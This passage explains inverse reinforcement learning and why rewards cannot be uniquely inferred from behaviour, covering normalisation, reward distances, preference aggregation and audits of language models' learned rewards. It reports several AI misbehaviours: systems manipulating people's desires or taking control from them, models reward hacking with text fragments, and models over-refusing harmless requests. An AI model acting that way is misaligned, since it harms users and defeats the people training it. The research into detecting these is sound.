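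Amin and Singh divided the ambiguity of rewards into differences of units and differences that new experiments can resolve. Mindermann and Armstrong add a third kind, which comes from not knowing the agent's planner and which new experiments may never resolve. For example, an agent that always chooses the worst action under −R will look the same in every environment as one that always chooses the best action under R.

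The second row of the table is an extreme case of the trade between β and R. Multiplying both by −1 leaves their product unchanged, because (−β)(−R) = βR. We ruled this out earlier by assuming that the agent is trying to do well, but nothing in the agent's choices supports that assumption.

### What is at stake

All five pairs predict the agent's behaviour equally well. The choice between them matters when somebody builds an assistant to pursue the agent's goals. An assistant that inferred weights of −0.5 and tried to maximise the resulting score would look for the slowest and most dangerous route in town.

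Mindermann and Armstrong measure the damage by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the one the assistant achieves. They use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. This is easy to show if the negative of every candidate reward function is also a candidate. Suppose R is the reward function with the largest gap, M, between the returns of its best and worst policies. If the assistant's policy has regret x under R, its return is M − x above the worst. Under −R the order of the policies reverses, so its regret is M − x. Since x and M − x add up to M, at least one of them must be M/2 or more.

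With two routes and rewards between −1 and 1, an assistant could limit its regret to half the maximum by tossing a coin, but its help would then be no better than a random choice. The result describes the worst case, though, and an observer with any reason to think R more likely than −R can do better on average.

An unknown planner also makes it hard to tell help from manipulation. Suppose a system shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product. One explanation is that the advertisements changed what they want, so buying the product now serves their interests. Another is that their desires did not change and the advertisements made them act against their interests. Both explanations fit the purchases. If the system is unsure which is right, it may calculate that it does best by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy.

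Even a system that knows what people want may conclude that it should take control from them, because an irrational person gets less reward than the system could get for them.

### Would a preference for simple explanations help?

Scientists also face infinitely many explanations that fit their data, and they prefer simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They ask whether the sensible planner and reward function would be the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour.

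They argue that no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself, because one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, is enough to generate the policy. But an observer can build several absurd pairs from the policy with only a few extra lines of code. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless. In another, the person greedily pursues a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fit the behaviour.

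The other part of the argument is that the sensible pair is much more complex because, unlike the absurd pairs, it has to specify exactly how irrational the person is in every situation. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full description of the bias has to include that difference. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and one person can change their mind about it after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would have to settle these questions too.

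Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that this part is a conjecture, and it has a weakness. Human behaviour is extremely complex, and the shortest program that generates it might work by representing a person's goals and imperfect reasoning. If so, the absurd pairs would have to contain the sensible pair, and would be slightly longer. Showing that the sensible pair is complex doesn't refute this, because there might still be no simpler way to generate the same behaviour. In the conjecture's defence, nobody has found a simple way to infer a person's biases from their behaviour, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

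The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the two pairs have almost the same complexity whether or not the conjecture is true. Choosing the shorter version doesn't settle which pair is right, because which one needs the minus signs depends on the programming language, and "choose the lowest" is no longer an instruction than "choose the highest". Control engineers routinely describe a well-designed machine as one that minimises costs, which is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the numbers are costs. The danger is that an assistant will take −R from the reversed pair and maximise it.

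Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, some of the simplest pairs are still absurd. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the pair in which the person wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the pair in which the person wants to do whatever they do. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude both of these pairs, but not the reversed pair.

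### Assumptions about people

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They suggest that researchers look for the smallest sufficient set.

With a few assumptions, an observer can infer a lot from behaviour. If we assume that the delivery agent values only speed and safety, in a weighted sum, and picks better routes more often according to the Boltzmann formula with a constant positive β, its choices among the three routes determine its trade-off ratio exactly. These assumptions exclude the habit-driven agent and the one that always chooses worst. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to an observer who will consider any planner, which few observers do.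 But strong assumptions can be wrong, and an observer who relies on them may be confident in a wrong conclusion.

One response is to build known human biases into the model. Skalse and Abate describe work on agents that discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward's appeal drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Other researchers have modelled people who avoid risk. Chan and colleagues tested many such biases in a 2021 study. Using the wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. This is encouraging because the formal guarantees don't specify how large the errors will be in practice.

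Another response is to learn the planner from data by watching someone in tasks where we know what they are trying to achieve. If they pick the better of two options 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more, then β is 1, and we can use that figure in tasks where their goals are unknown. The known tasks also settle the sign of β, since someone who picks the better option most of the time isn't trying to do badly. The method works only if they reason the same way in both kinds of task and really care about the goal we gave them.

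A less demanding version starts with a planner close to the Boltzmann formula and adapts it to the person's behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call an early attempt at this promising. In a 2019 study, Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that the study found considerable practical difficulties with the approach.

### Evidence other than choices

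Asking people what they want does not solve the problem by itself, because answering is also behaviour, and a sufficiently strange planner can explain any answer. Answers can also change with the order of the questions. They are useful evidence if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so, but that is another normative assumption.

The mechanism that produces the choices may be more informative than the choices themselves. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each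 other, but both lead to the same call.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code, which could tell us whether she is trying to win or lose when her call alone does not. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the estimate is above one half, she is playing for money, but if it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the estimate is below one half, she is trying to lose.

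We would still have to be sure that a variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. If it held her chance of losing, the same code would mean the opposite. A programmer can often check this by seeing how the program computes the number. A brain has no variable names, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents before using it to decide which Alice was at the table.

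## How do reward learning methods fix a scale, and when does the choice matter?

A program that learns rewards usually has to output a single reward function, even when many fit the data, so it needs a normalisation, which is a convention for choosing one. Some normalisations only set the unit, like choosing metres over feet. Others also choose between reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other settings, so they add an assumption about what the agent wants.

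### Setting the size of the weights

Suppose an express van gives speed three times as much weight as safety, and a school van weights the two equally. Here are their weights (speed, then safety) under four conventions.

| Convention | Express van | School van |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Weight vector has length one | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Largest weight is one | (1, 0.33) | (1, 1) |
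| Safety has a weight of one | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each van's trade-off ratio is the same in every row, but comparisons between the vans change with the convention. The weight on speed appears larger for the express van than for the school van under three of the conventions, and equal under the other.

Weights that add up to zero, such as 1 on speed and −1 on noise, can't be rescaled to sum to one. Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only non-negative weights, which assumes they already know whether the agent likes or dislikes each objective. Fixing the length of the weight vector allows negative weights, but any real difference in how much two agents care then shows up as a difference in how randomly they choose, as in Virk and colleagues' games.

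When a reward function gives a number to each state, a common convention is to rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. Each rescaled reward then depends on the lowest and highest rewards, even if the agent never visits the states that have them. If a street is worth −1, a delivery 10 and an unvisited quarry a million, the rescaled rewards for the street and the delivery differ by only 0.000011.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require the rewards themselves to be non-negative and sum to one. Their method learns from several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the researcher sets a limit ε on how far the demonstrator's return can fall short of the best possible return, and the method keeps every reward function that satisfies all the limits. Without a fixed scale, the limits would exclude no preferences, because shrinking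 any reward function enough brings every shortfall below its limit.

### Maximising a gap

A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere also satisfies the limits, because it makes every policy optimal. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues look for the reward function that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a baseline policy known to be worse. This works only if the rewards are bounded. If one reward function gives a gap of 2, multiplying it by ten gives a gap of 20, so without a bound there is no maximum.

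The bound fixes the unit, but the baseline can determine the trade-off. Suppose the delivery agent's true weights on speed and safety are equal, and it takes Balanced. Let the inferred weights sum to one, with w on speed. Balanced is optimal for w between 0.375 and 0.625. If the baseline is Fast, the gap is 7 − (2 + 8w) = 5 − 8w. Within that range it is largest at w = 0.375, so the program gives safety 1.67 times the weight of speed. If the baseline is Cautious, the gap is 8w − 3, which is largest at w = 0.625, so the same behaviour gives the reverse ratio.

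Another approach fixes the gap and minimises the weights. It requires the agent's choice to beat every rival by at least 1, and picks the shortest weight vector that achieves this. For the original three routes, the conditions are

$$-3w_1 + 5w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 5w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$$

and the answer is (0.5, 0.5), which is correct only because the routes happen to be symmetrical. If the town opens the tunnel, with a speed of 12 and a safety of 1, the agent still takes Balanced, but there is now a third condition, −5w₁ + 6w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector becomes (0.6, 0.67). The agent hasn't changed, but a closer rival has made both the weights and their ratio different.

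### A reference action

Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the reference action was replacing the engine. Kang goes through a proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar, that this is enough to determine every other reward if the agent is noisy with β = 1 and the observer knows its policy, its discount factor and the effects of its actions. The value of each state satisfies

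$$V(s) = r_{\text{ref}}(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \log \pi(\text{ref} \mid s)$$

where s′ is the state that follows the reference action. Only V is unknown, and the equation has exactly one solution. The last term is large when the agent rarely takes the reference action, which is a sign that the state offers something better. The reward for any action a is then

$$R(s,a) = V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

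where s′ now follows action a.

Suppose a van is either at the depot or at a customer's house, and at each step it can wait or drive to the other place. It waits 20% of the time at the depot and 50% of the time at the house, and γ = 0.9. If waiting has a reward of 0 in both places, the depot has a value of 16.1 and the house 6.9. Driving to the house then has a reward of 9.6 and driving back has a reward of −8.2.

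Now suppose that waiting at the depot costs 1 per step because of a parking fee the observer didn't know about. The correct rewards are then −0.4 for driving to the house and 0.8 for driving back. An error of 1 in the reference reward causes an error of 10 in the reward for driving to the house, because a fee of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10. Kang correctly describes the reference action as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but the resulting rewards reflect the agent's preferences only if the reference rewards are right.

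The scale still comes from assuming that β = 1, not from the reference action. A second known reward could set it. For example, if waiting really is free and driving to the house earns $19, each unit of learned reward is worth about $2.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the method to cases where the observer knows an average of the rewards in each state instead of the reward for one action. For instance, a hospital could use past outcomes under standard care. This helps when there is no obvious reference action, or when the agent takes the reference action too rarely for a reliable estimate.

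### A prior over rewards

Bayesian methods give every candidate reward function a prior probability and update it using the observed behaviour. If two candidates predict the same behaviour, the data cannot change their relative probability. Suppose the prior makes weights of (0.5, 0.5) with β = 1 four times as likely as weights of (5, 5) with β = 0.1. After a million observations, they will still be four times as likely. This ratio comes entirely from the observer's prior, though it could be mistaken for a finding about how strongly the agent cares.

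### Do these methods recover the weights?

A method can produce good behaviour from the wrong weights, so it matters whether an experiment measures the behaviour or the weights. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) measured both. The researchers trained a simulated household robot to search for objects under many different weightings of five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. They then froze the robot's policy and used three kinds of evidence from people to estimate the weights for five scenarios, such as searching quietly while a child sleeps.

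The researchers used a demonstration to look for the weights that would have made the robot most likely to do the same. For comparisons, people chose between single journeys or between groups of journeys, with each group generated from one set of weights. ChatGPT proposed the weights when the input was written instructions.

They used cosine similarity to compare the estimates with weights chosen by human experts. This measure is 1 when two sets of weights have the same ratios, whatever their scale. They also showed people pairs of journeys generated for different scenarios and recorded how often people preferred the journey meant for the scenario in question (guessing would give 50%).

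| Evidence | Similarity to experts' weights | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Written instructions | 0.614 | 60.0% |
| 50 comparisons of single journeys | 0.358 | 55.2% |

The methods rank differently on the two measures. Written instructions came fourth for the weights but second for behaviour. Fifty comparisons of single journeys gave much worse weights than one demonstration, but the robot's resulting behaviour was about equally popular. Giving all five objectives equal weight, without any information from the user, would have produced more accurate weights than those fifty comparisons, because equal weights have a similarity of at least 0.447 with any non-negative weights.

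The robot's behaviour also reveals little about some of the weights. Searches took 51.8 steps on average when Hwang and colleagues gave speed four times the weight of every other objective, and 51.9 when they gave safety that weight instead.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tested a program on a mix of ten journeys by an agent that likes grass and ten by an agent that likes rocks. The program sorted the journeys into two groups, estimated weights for each group, and inferred which squares were forbidden to both agents. A chart shows that it found each agent's favourite terrain, but the numerical scores measure only the forbidden squares and how well the model fits the journeys.

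How well a model fits the journeys is a weak test of its weights. The two agents had opposite tastes, but a model with one set of weights fitted almost as well as a model with two. Over 50 repetitions, the second set raised the average log-likelihood of a journey only from −203.732 to −203.699, which makes each journey about 3% more probable.

Kim and colleagues measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return under the learned reward. In a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a standard method that assumes noisy agents. This is good evidence that their method can combine partial skills. The shortfall isn't a complete test of the learned reward, because a constant reward function would make it zero.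 Maximising the return gap rules out constant functions.

In a second experiment, a language model had to solve arithmetic problems by calling tools. Kim and colleagues used a different measure here, partly because the shortfall depends on the reward's scale. They counted how often the learned reward was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one. This happened 70% of the time with their method and 32% with the standard method. A constant reward would score 50%.

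Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, measure the error in the weights as an angle, which doesn't depend on scale. In their theory, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. If the noise level is known, they can also bound the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors.

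### Distances that ignore scale

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, since equivalent functions can assign very different numbers. Two better measures are EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, and STARC, a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both *canonicalise* each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard version that is unaffected by potential shaping. They then divide that version by a measure of its size to remove the scale, and compare the results.

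One way to canonicalise is to pick a fixed policy and replace the reward for each move with that move's advantage over the policy:

$$C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')] - V(s)$$

where V is the value of each state under the fixed policy. If the policy is to wait forever, then waiting always has a canonical reward of 0, just as it would with waiting as a reference action. The table applies this to the van that moves between the depot and the house. Function B is function A after shaping and doubling, while function C has different priorities.

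| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to house | 8 | 25 | 6 |
| Wait at house | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Drive back | −6 | −22 | −8 |
| Canonical rewards for the two drives | (8, −6) | (16, −12) | (6, −8) |
| Divided by their length | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |

For function B, waiting forever at the house has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. So driving there has a canonical reward of 25 − 9 = 16, and driving back has a canonical reward of −22 + 10 = −12. After the division, A and B are identical, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between A and C is 0.28, and the distance between A and −A is 2, the largest possible. If we had subtracted the original numbers, B would have been about eight times as far from A as C is.

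The distance of 0.28 matters for behaviour. Under A the van should keep driving back and forth, while under C it should drive to the house and stay there. If the van starts at the depot, the best policy for C earns 8 under A, compared with a maximum of 13.7.

EPIC removes the shaping by averaging over a chosen distribution of states and actions, then measures the correlation between the two reward functions. Unlike EPIC, STARC uses the environment's transition probabilities, so it can also ignore changes that redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one function instead of the other loses little return relative to the range of possible returns, although how little depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate use these distances to measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one.

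### When does a wrong scale do harm?

A simple test is to multiply the learned reward by ten, leave everything else alone, and see whether any decision changes.

If the program only maximises the learned reward, the choice of scale doesn't affect its decisions. This holds even in a new environment or with a new discount factor, where shaping errors can do harm.

The scale of a learned reward matters when an engineer adds another term to it. Suppose the learned reward is 7 for Fast and 6 for Balanced, and the engineer adds a safety penalty of 2 for taking Fast. The totals are 5 and 6, so the van takes Balanced. If the learned rewards were three times as large, the totals with the same penalty would be 19 and 18, and the van would take Fast.

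The KL penalty used in training language models is another such term, since the result depends on the reward divided by the penalty's weight, λ. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) point out that a reward known only up to scale still determines all the models a developer can get by varying λ. A developer who tries several values and keeps the best model therefore doesn't need to know the scale, but one who reuses λ from an earlier project might get a very different model. With λ = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 between two answers multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one by 7.4. If the rewards were three times as large, it would multiply them by 403. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward can grow in this way during training.

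Absolute thresholds also depend on scale. If the delivery agent must call a human whenever its best route scores below 10, it will always call with weights of (0.5, 0.5), because Balanced scores 7, and never call with weights of (1, 1). Kim and colleagues note that their limits on each demonstrator's shortfall must change in proportion to the scale of the rewards.

Sometimes only part of the reward has an unknown scale. In the model by Drago and colleagues, people's comparisons of journeys that involve several objectives determine the sum of the objectives but not how strongly they conflict. Suppose there are two objectives and the learned conflict is a fifth of its true strength. A developer who asks for a weight of w on speed then gets an actual weight of 0.5 + 0.2(w − 0.5). Even if the developer tries every w from 0 to 1, the actual weight only ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The delivery agent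 chooses Balanced at all of these weights, so the developer would never discover Fast or Cautious. The error would do no harm if the developer wanted equal weights, because asking for 0.5 gives an actual weight of 0.5.

### Combining different kinds of feedback

A person may steer a robot clumsily but be good at judging which of two journeys is better. Their demonstrations then have a lower β than their comparisons. If the robot learns about speed from one kind of data and about safety from the other, assuming a single β will distort its estimate of the trade-off between them, as it does whenever β varies between decisions.

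Using simulations and real users, Ghosal and colleagues found in 2023 that estimating β separately for each type of feedback led to better rewards than assuming a default value, even when people's mistakes were systematic. Overestimating people's reliability could be especially damaging. The formula suggests why. If one option is better by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time, but an observer who assumes β = 5 expects this only 0.7% of the time. The observer will therefore treat an ordinary slip as strong evidence that the worse option is better.

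### Adding up people's rewards

Suppose Asha and Ben share a delivery van, and a program learns a reward function for each of them, then picks the route with the highest total reward.

| Route | Asha | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's rewards tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Tripling Ben's rewards changes the group's decision from Fast to Cautious, although Ben would make the same choices on his own with either set of rewards. Amin and Singh's view that the unit is superficial holds for each person separately, but not for the total.

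Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and each member satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and the group respects unanimous preferences. His theorem doesn't determine the weights.

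Normalising the rewards sets those weights, and so builds in a view about fairness. If we rescale Asha's and Ben's rewards to run from 0 to 1, each person's favourite route gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the totals tie. With only two options, this amounts to a vote, so someone who barely minds which route the van takes has as much influence as someone whose medicine is on board.

Training a language model on many people's comparisons raises the same problem. The standard method fits one reward function to everyone's answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula applied to pairs. Aouad and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose 70% of people value a new option 1 unit more than the existing one, and the other 30% value it 10 units less. The new option is worse on average, by 2.3 units (0.7 − 3 = −2.3). But the mild supporters choose it 73% of the time and the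 opponents almost never do, so it wins 51% of comparisons. The fitted reward therefore ranks it higher, and would still do so if the opponents disliked it a thousand times more, because they already reject it almost every time.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the standard method in effect weights each person by how variable their answers are, so people who always give the same answer have little influence on the result.

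Their criticism depends on everyone's choices being equally noisy. The opponents would give the same answers if they valued the option at only 1 less but had β = 10. The average would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the standard method would have given the right decision. We can't tell from choices alone which description of the opponents is correct.

Aouad and colleagues propose estimating people's average preferences with the sign estimator, which finds the reward function that matches the most answers. It ranks options correctly if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always prefers the option with the higher average utility. Utilities in the 70–30 example aren't symmetrical, and the sign estimator would also rank the new option higher, because that option wins 51% of comparisons.

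They tested the method on simulated users modelled on real people, without assuming symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° with the standard method to 41°, and disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. A 41° error is large and would have caused disagreement on 23% of pairs if the differences between options had pointed equally in all directions, so the 8% figure partly reflects which pairs people had to judge.

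Another way to understand the standard method is as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, it ranks answers by their *Borda score*, which is the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 70% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, the scores are

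$$A = \frac{0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7}{3} = 0.63, \qquad B = \frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.60$$

so A has the highest reward. If someone now adds a paraphrase of C to the list, A's score rises to 0.65 and B's to 0.70, because B always beats C and now does so twice. B becomes the best answer, although nobody's opinion has changed and 70% of people still prefer A. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a particular risk for language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer.

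Many developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Answer A wins all its contests by 70 to 30, so it ranks first with or without the paraphrase. But this rule ignores the size of each majority as well as the strength of each person's preferences.

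Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still fits a single set of reward differences to everyone's answers, with no theory of whose preferences should count.

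## What have attempts to infer the objectives of language models found?

Researchers have tried to infer a language model's objectives from the text it writes and from the choices it states when asked. Both methods produce numbers that look like rewards or utilities, and the question is which features of those numbers the evidence supports.

### Turning a language model into an IRL problem

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) apply IRL to language models in much the same way. The state is a prompt, the action is the model's whole answer, and the episode then ends. The researchers first train a model on a reward they know, such as a classifier's score for how free of abuse a text is. Without using that knowledge, they then try to reconstruct the reward from the model's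 answers, and compare the result with the original.

Each demonstration pairs an answer from the trained model with one or more answers to the same prompt from the model before training. The researchers fit a reward model that gives the trained model's answer the higher score. Bou and colleagues' reward model is a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses to represent a text internally. Beigi and colleagues train a larger network to pick the trained model's answer out of a set of five.

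This can recover a reward because a KL penalty of strength λ makes the optimal model's probability of giving an answer proportional to the earlier model's probability times exp(R/λ). Suppose a model replied politely to an insult 20% of the time before training and 60% of the time afterwards, and was otherwise rude. We see one reply from each version, one polite and one rude. The probability that the polite one came from the trained model is

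$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.857$$

The log-odds are 1.79, which is the difference in reward between the two replies divided by λ. If λ = 1, the polite reply's reward was 1.79 higher, and if λ = 0.1, it was 0.18 higher. We can't tell which from the text alone, for the same reason that we can't separate a noisy agent's rewards from its temperature by observing its choices.

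Beigi and colleagues prove that the answers also leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. We could add 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt without changing any prediction, so we can use the learned reward to compare two answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts.

The method accounts only for behaviour that changed during training. If the earlier and later versions of a model flatter the user equally often, the reconstructed reward for flattery is zero, even if both do it often. An auditor also needs samples from the earlier version, which the developer may not have released.

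### Does more evidence narrow down the reward?

Bou and colleagues infer a probability distribution over all the candidate rewards, rather than a single best one. They start with a bell-shaped prior over the reward's weights, centred on zero, and update it to get this distribution, called the posterior. The prior and an assumed temperature set the reward's scale. They tested the method on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, which they had trained to write less toxic text.

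To test whether more evidence reduces the ambiguity, the researchers split the demonstrations into five rounds and measured the posterior's volume by the logarithm of its determinant. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this was −196 after one round and −897 after five, although accuracy at ranking pairs of answers hardly differed (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that the extra rounds made the reward more identifiable, not just better fitted.

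The conclusion is doubtful, because the approximation behind it treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. For the agent whose routes always have equal safety and quietness, an observer can learn only the sum of the two weights from its behaviour. If the observer starts with a variance of 1 for each weight and measures the sum with an error variance of 1/99, each weight still has a variance of about 0.5, because the observer doesn't know how the sum is divided. The independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01, which makes both weights look nearly certain when the data can't determine either one. The numbers that represent a text are usually correlated, so the posterior's volume could shrink a great deal while much of the ambiguity remained.

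The posterior was more useful as a warning about unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to pick out the affected answers. The variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 86 to 88% of the time, while a toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance. This variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, largely because the reward is a weighted sum of features, so its variance grows as the features move further from their average, whether or not the inferred weights are right.

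Patel and colleagues try to narrow the candidates by focusing on "failures", which are pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. An ordinary pair requires θ · d ≥ 0, where θ lists the weights and d lists the differences between the two answers' features. A failure must satisfy the stricter condition θ · d ≥ M for some positive margin M. They prove that adding this stricter condition always shrinks the feasible reward set.

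Much of that reduction affects only the scale of the weights. If θ · d = 0.1 for a failure and the margin M is 1, the stricter condition excludes θ but allows 10θ, which ranks every pair of answers identically. The only ratios between weights that it newly excludes are those that leave a failure exactly tied. In practice the algorithm also limits the size of some weights, so the margin affects which reward it picks. But if the candidates removed were close to the truth, the remaining ones may be further from it on average.

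One example comes from their results on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. AUC is the probability that the inferred reward scores a randomly chosen non-toxic text above a randomly chosen toxic one. The distance from the true reward is a version of STARC, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | How it finds failures | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Not used | 0.894 | 0.686 |
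| Maximum entropy | Not used | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin | Toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy | Toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin | Its own scores | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | Its own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The method with the best AUC has the second-largest distance from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that finding failures from the method's own scores gives the lowest distance, but their table shows the opposite. Using toxicity labels did bring the inferred reward closer to the true reward. But an auditor who doesn't know a model's objective wouldn't have such labels, because choosing what to label requires guessing the objective.

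### Scale, trade-offs and rankings

Beigi and colleagues compared their reconstructions with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the model before training. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88% of pairs. These results are good evidence that the method recovers most of a ranking, but they don't show whether it recovers the scale, since multiplying the reconstructed rewards by any positive number would leave all these figures unchanged.

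None of the three studies tests whether IRL can recover the trade-off ratio between two objectives that a developer combined. Bou and colleagues examined toxicity and helpfulness in separate experiments and, like Patel and colleagues, left the study of several objectives at once to future work. ArmoRM, the reward model that Beigi and colleagues found hardest to reconstruct, does combine several objectives, but they compared only its overall score. Even a perfect reconstruction might not reveal the developer's nominal weights, because training can turn them into a different effective trade-off.

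### Retraining a model on the inferred reward

All three groups also retrained the earlier model on the inferred reward and checked whether it then behaved like the trained one. This can reveal faults that measuring accuracy misses. When Bou and colleagues retrained Llama on the reward from the first round alone, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Patel and colleagues' method reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

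Passing the test is weaker evidence that the reward is right. Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of reproducing a trained model and measured the average true reward of each copy's answers.

| Model | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.15 |
| Copy made by imitating the answers | 3.78 |
| Copy retrained on the inferred reward | 4.41 |
| Copy made with DPO | 4.52 |
| Original trained model | 4.55 |

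DPO never builds a separate reward model, yet it made the closest copy. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they only need a reward that explains the change in behaviour and that they can break into parts, not the exact training reward. Similarly, in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the copy drove well with weights that could be wrong. Retraining can show that a reward is faulty, but it can't identify the training reward, because many rewards work on similar prompts.

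The method learns R/λ, so to get the trained model back we should retrain with a penalty of 1, whatever λ was originally. If λ was 0.1 and we reused it, the polite reply's advantage in the earlier example would be 17.9 instead of 1.79, and the model would almost never be rude.

### Finding reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward mainly to find which features of an answer earn undeserved credit. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward then becomes a sum of contributions, one from each active feature. They flag a feature if its average contribution on known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution.

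For a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, this method flagged 22 features, including restatement and padding. For a model that refused too many requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging. The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward score. Retraining with a penalty on these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

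The missing scale doesn't affect which features stand out here, because multiplying the reward by ten multiplies both a feature's contribution and its standard deviation by ten. The coefficients of two features still don't give a trade-off ratio between objectives, because the features have no natural units. The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the type of hacking it is meant to detect, so it may miss types that nobody has noticed yet.

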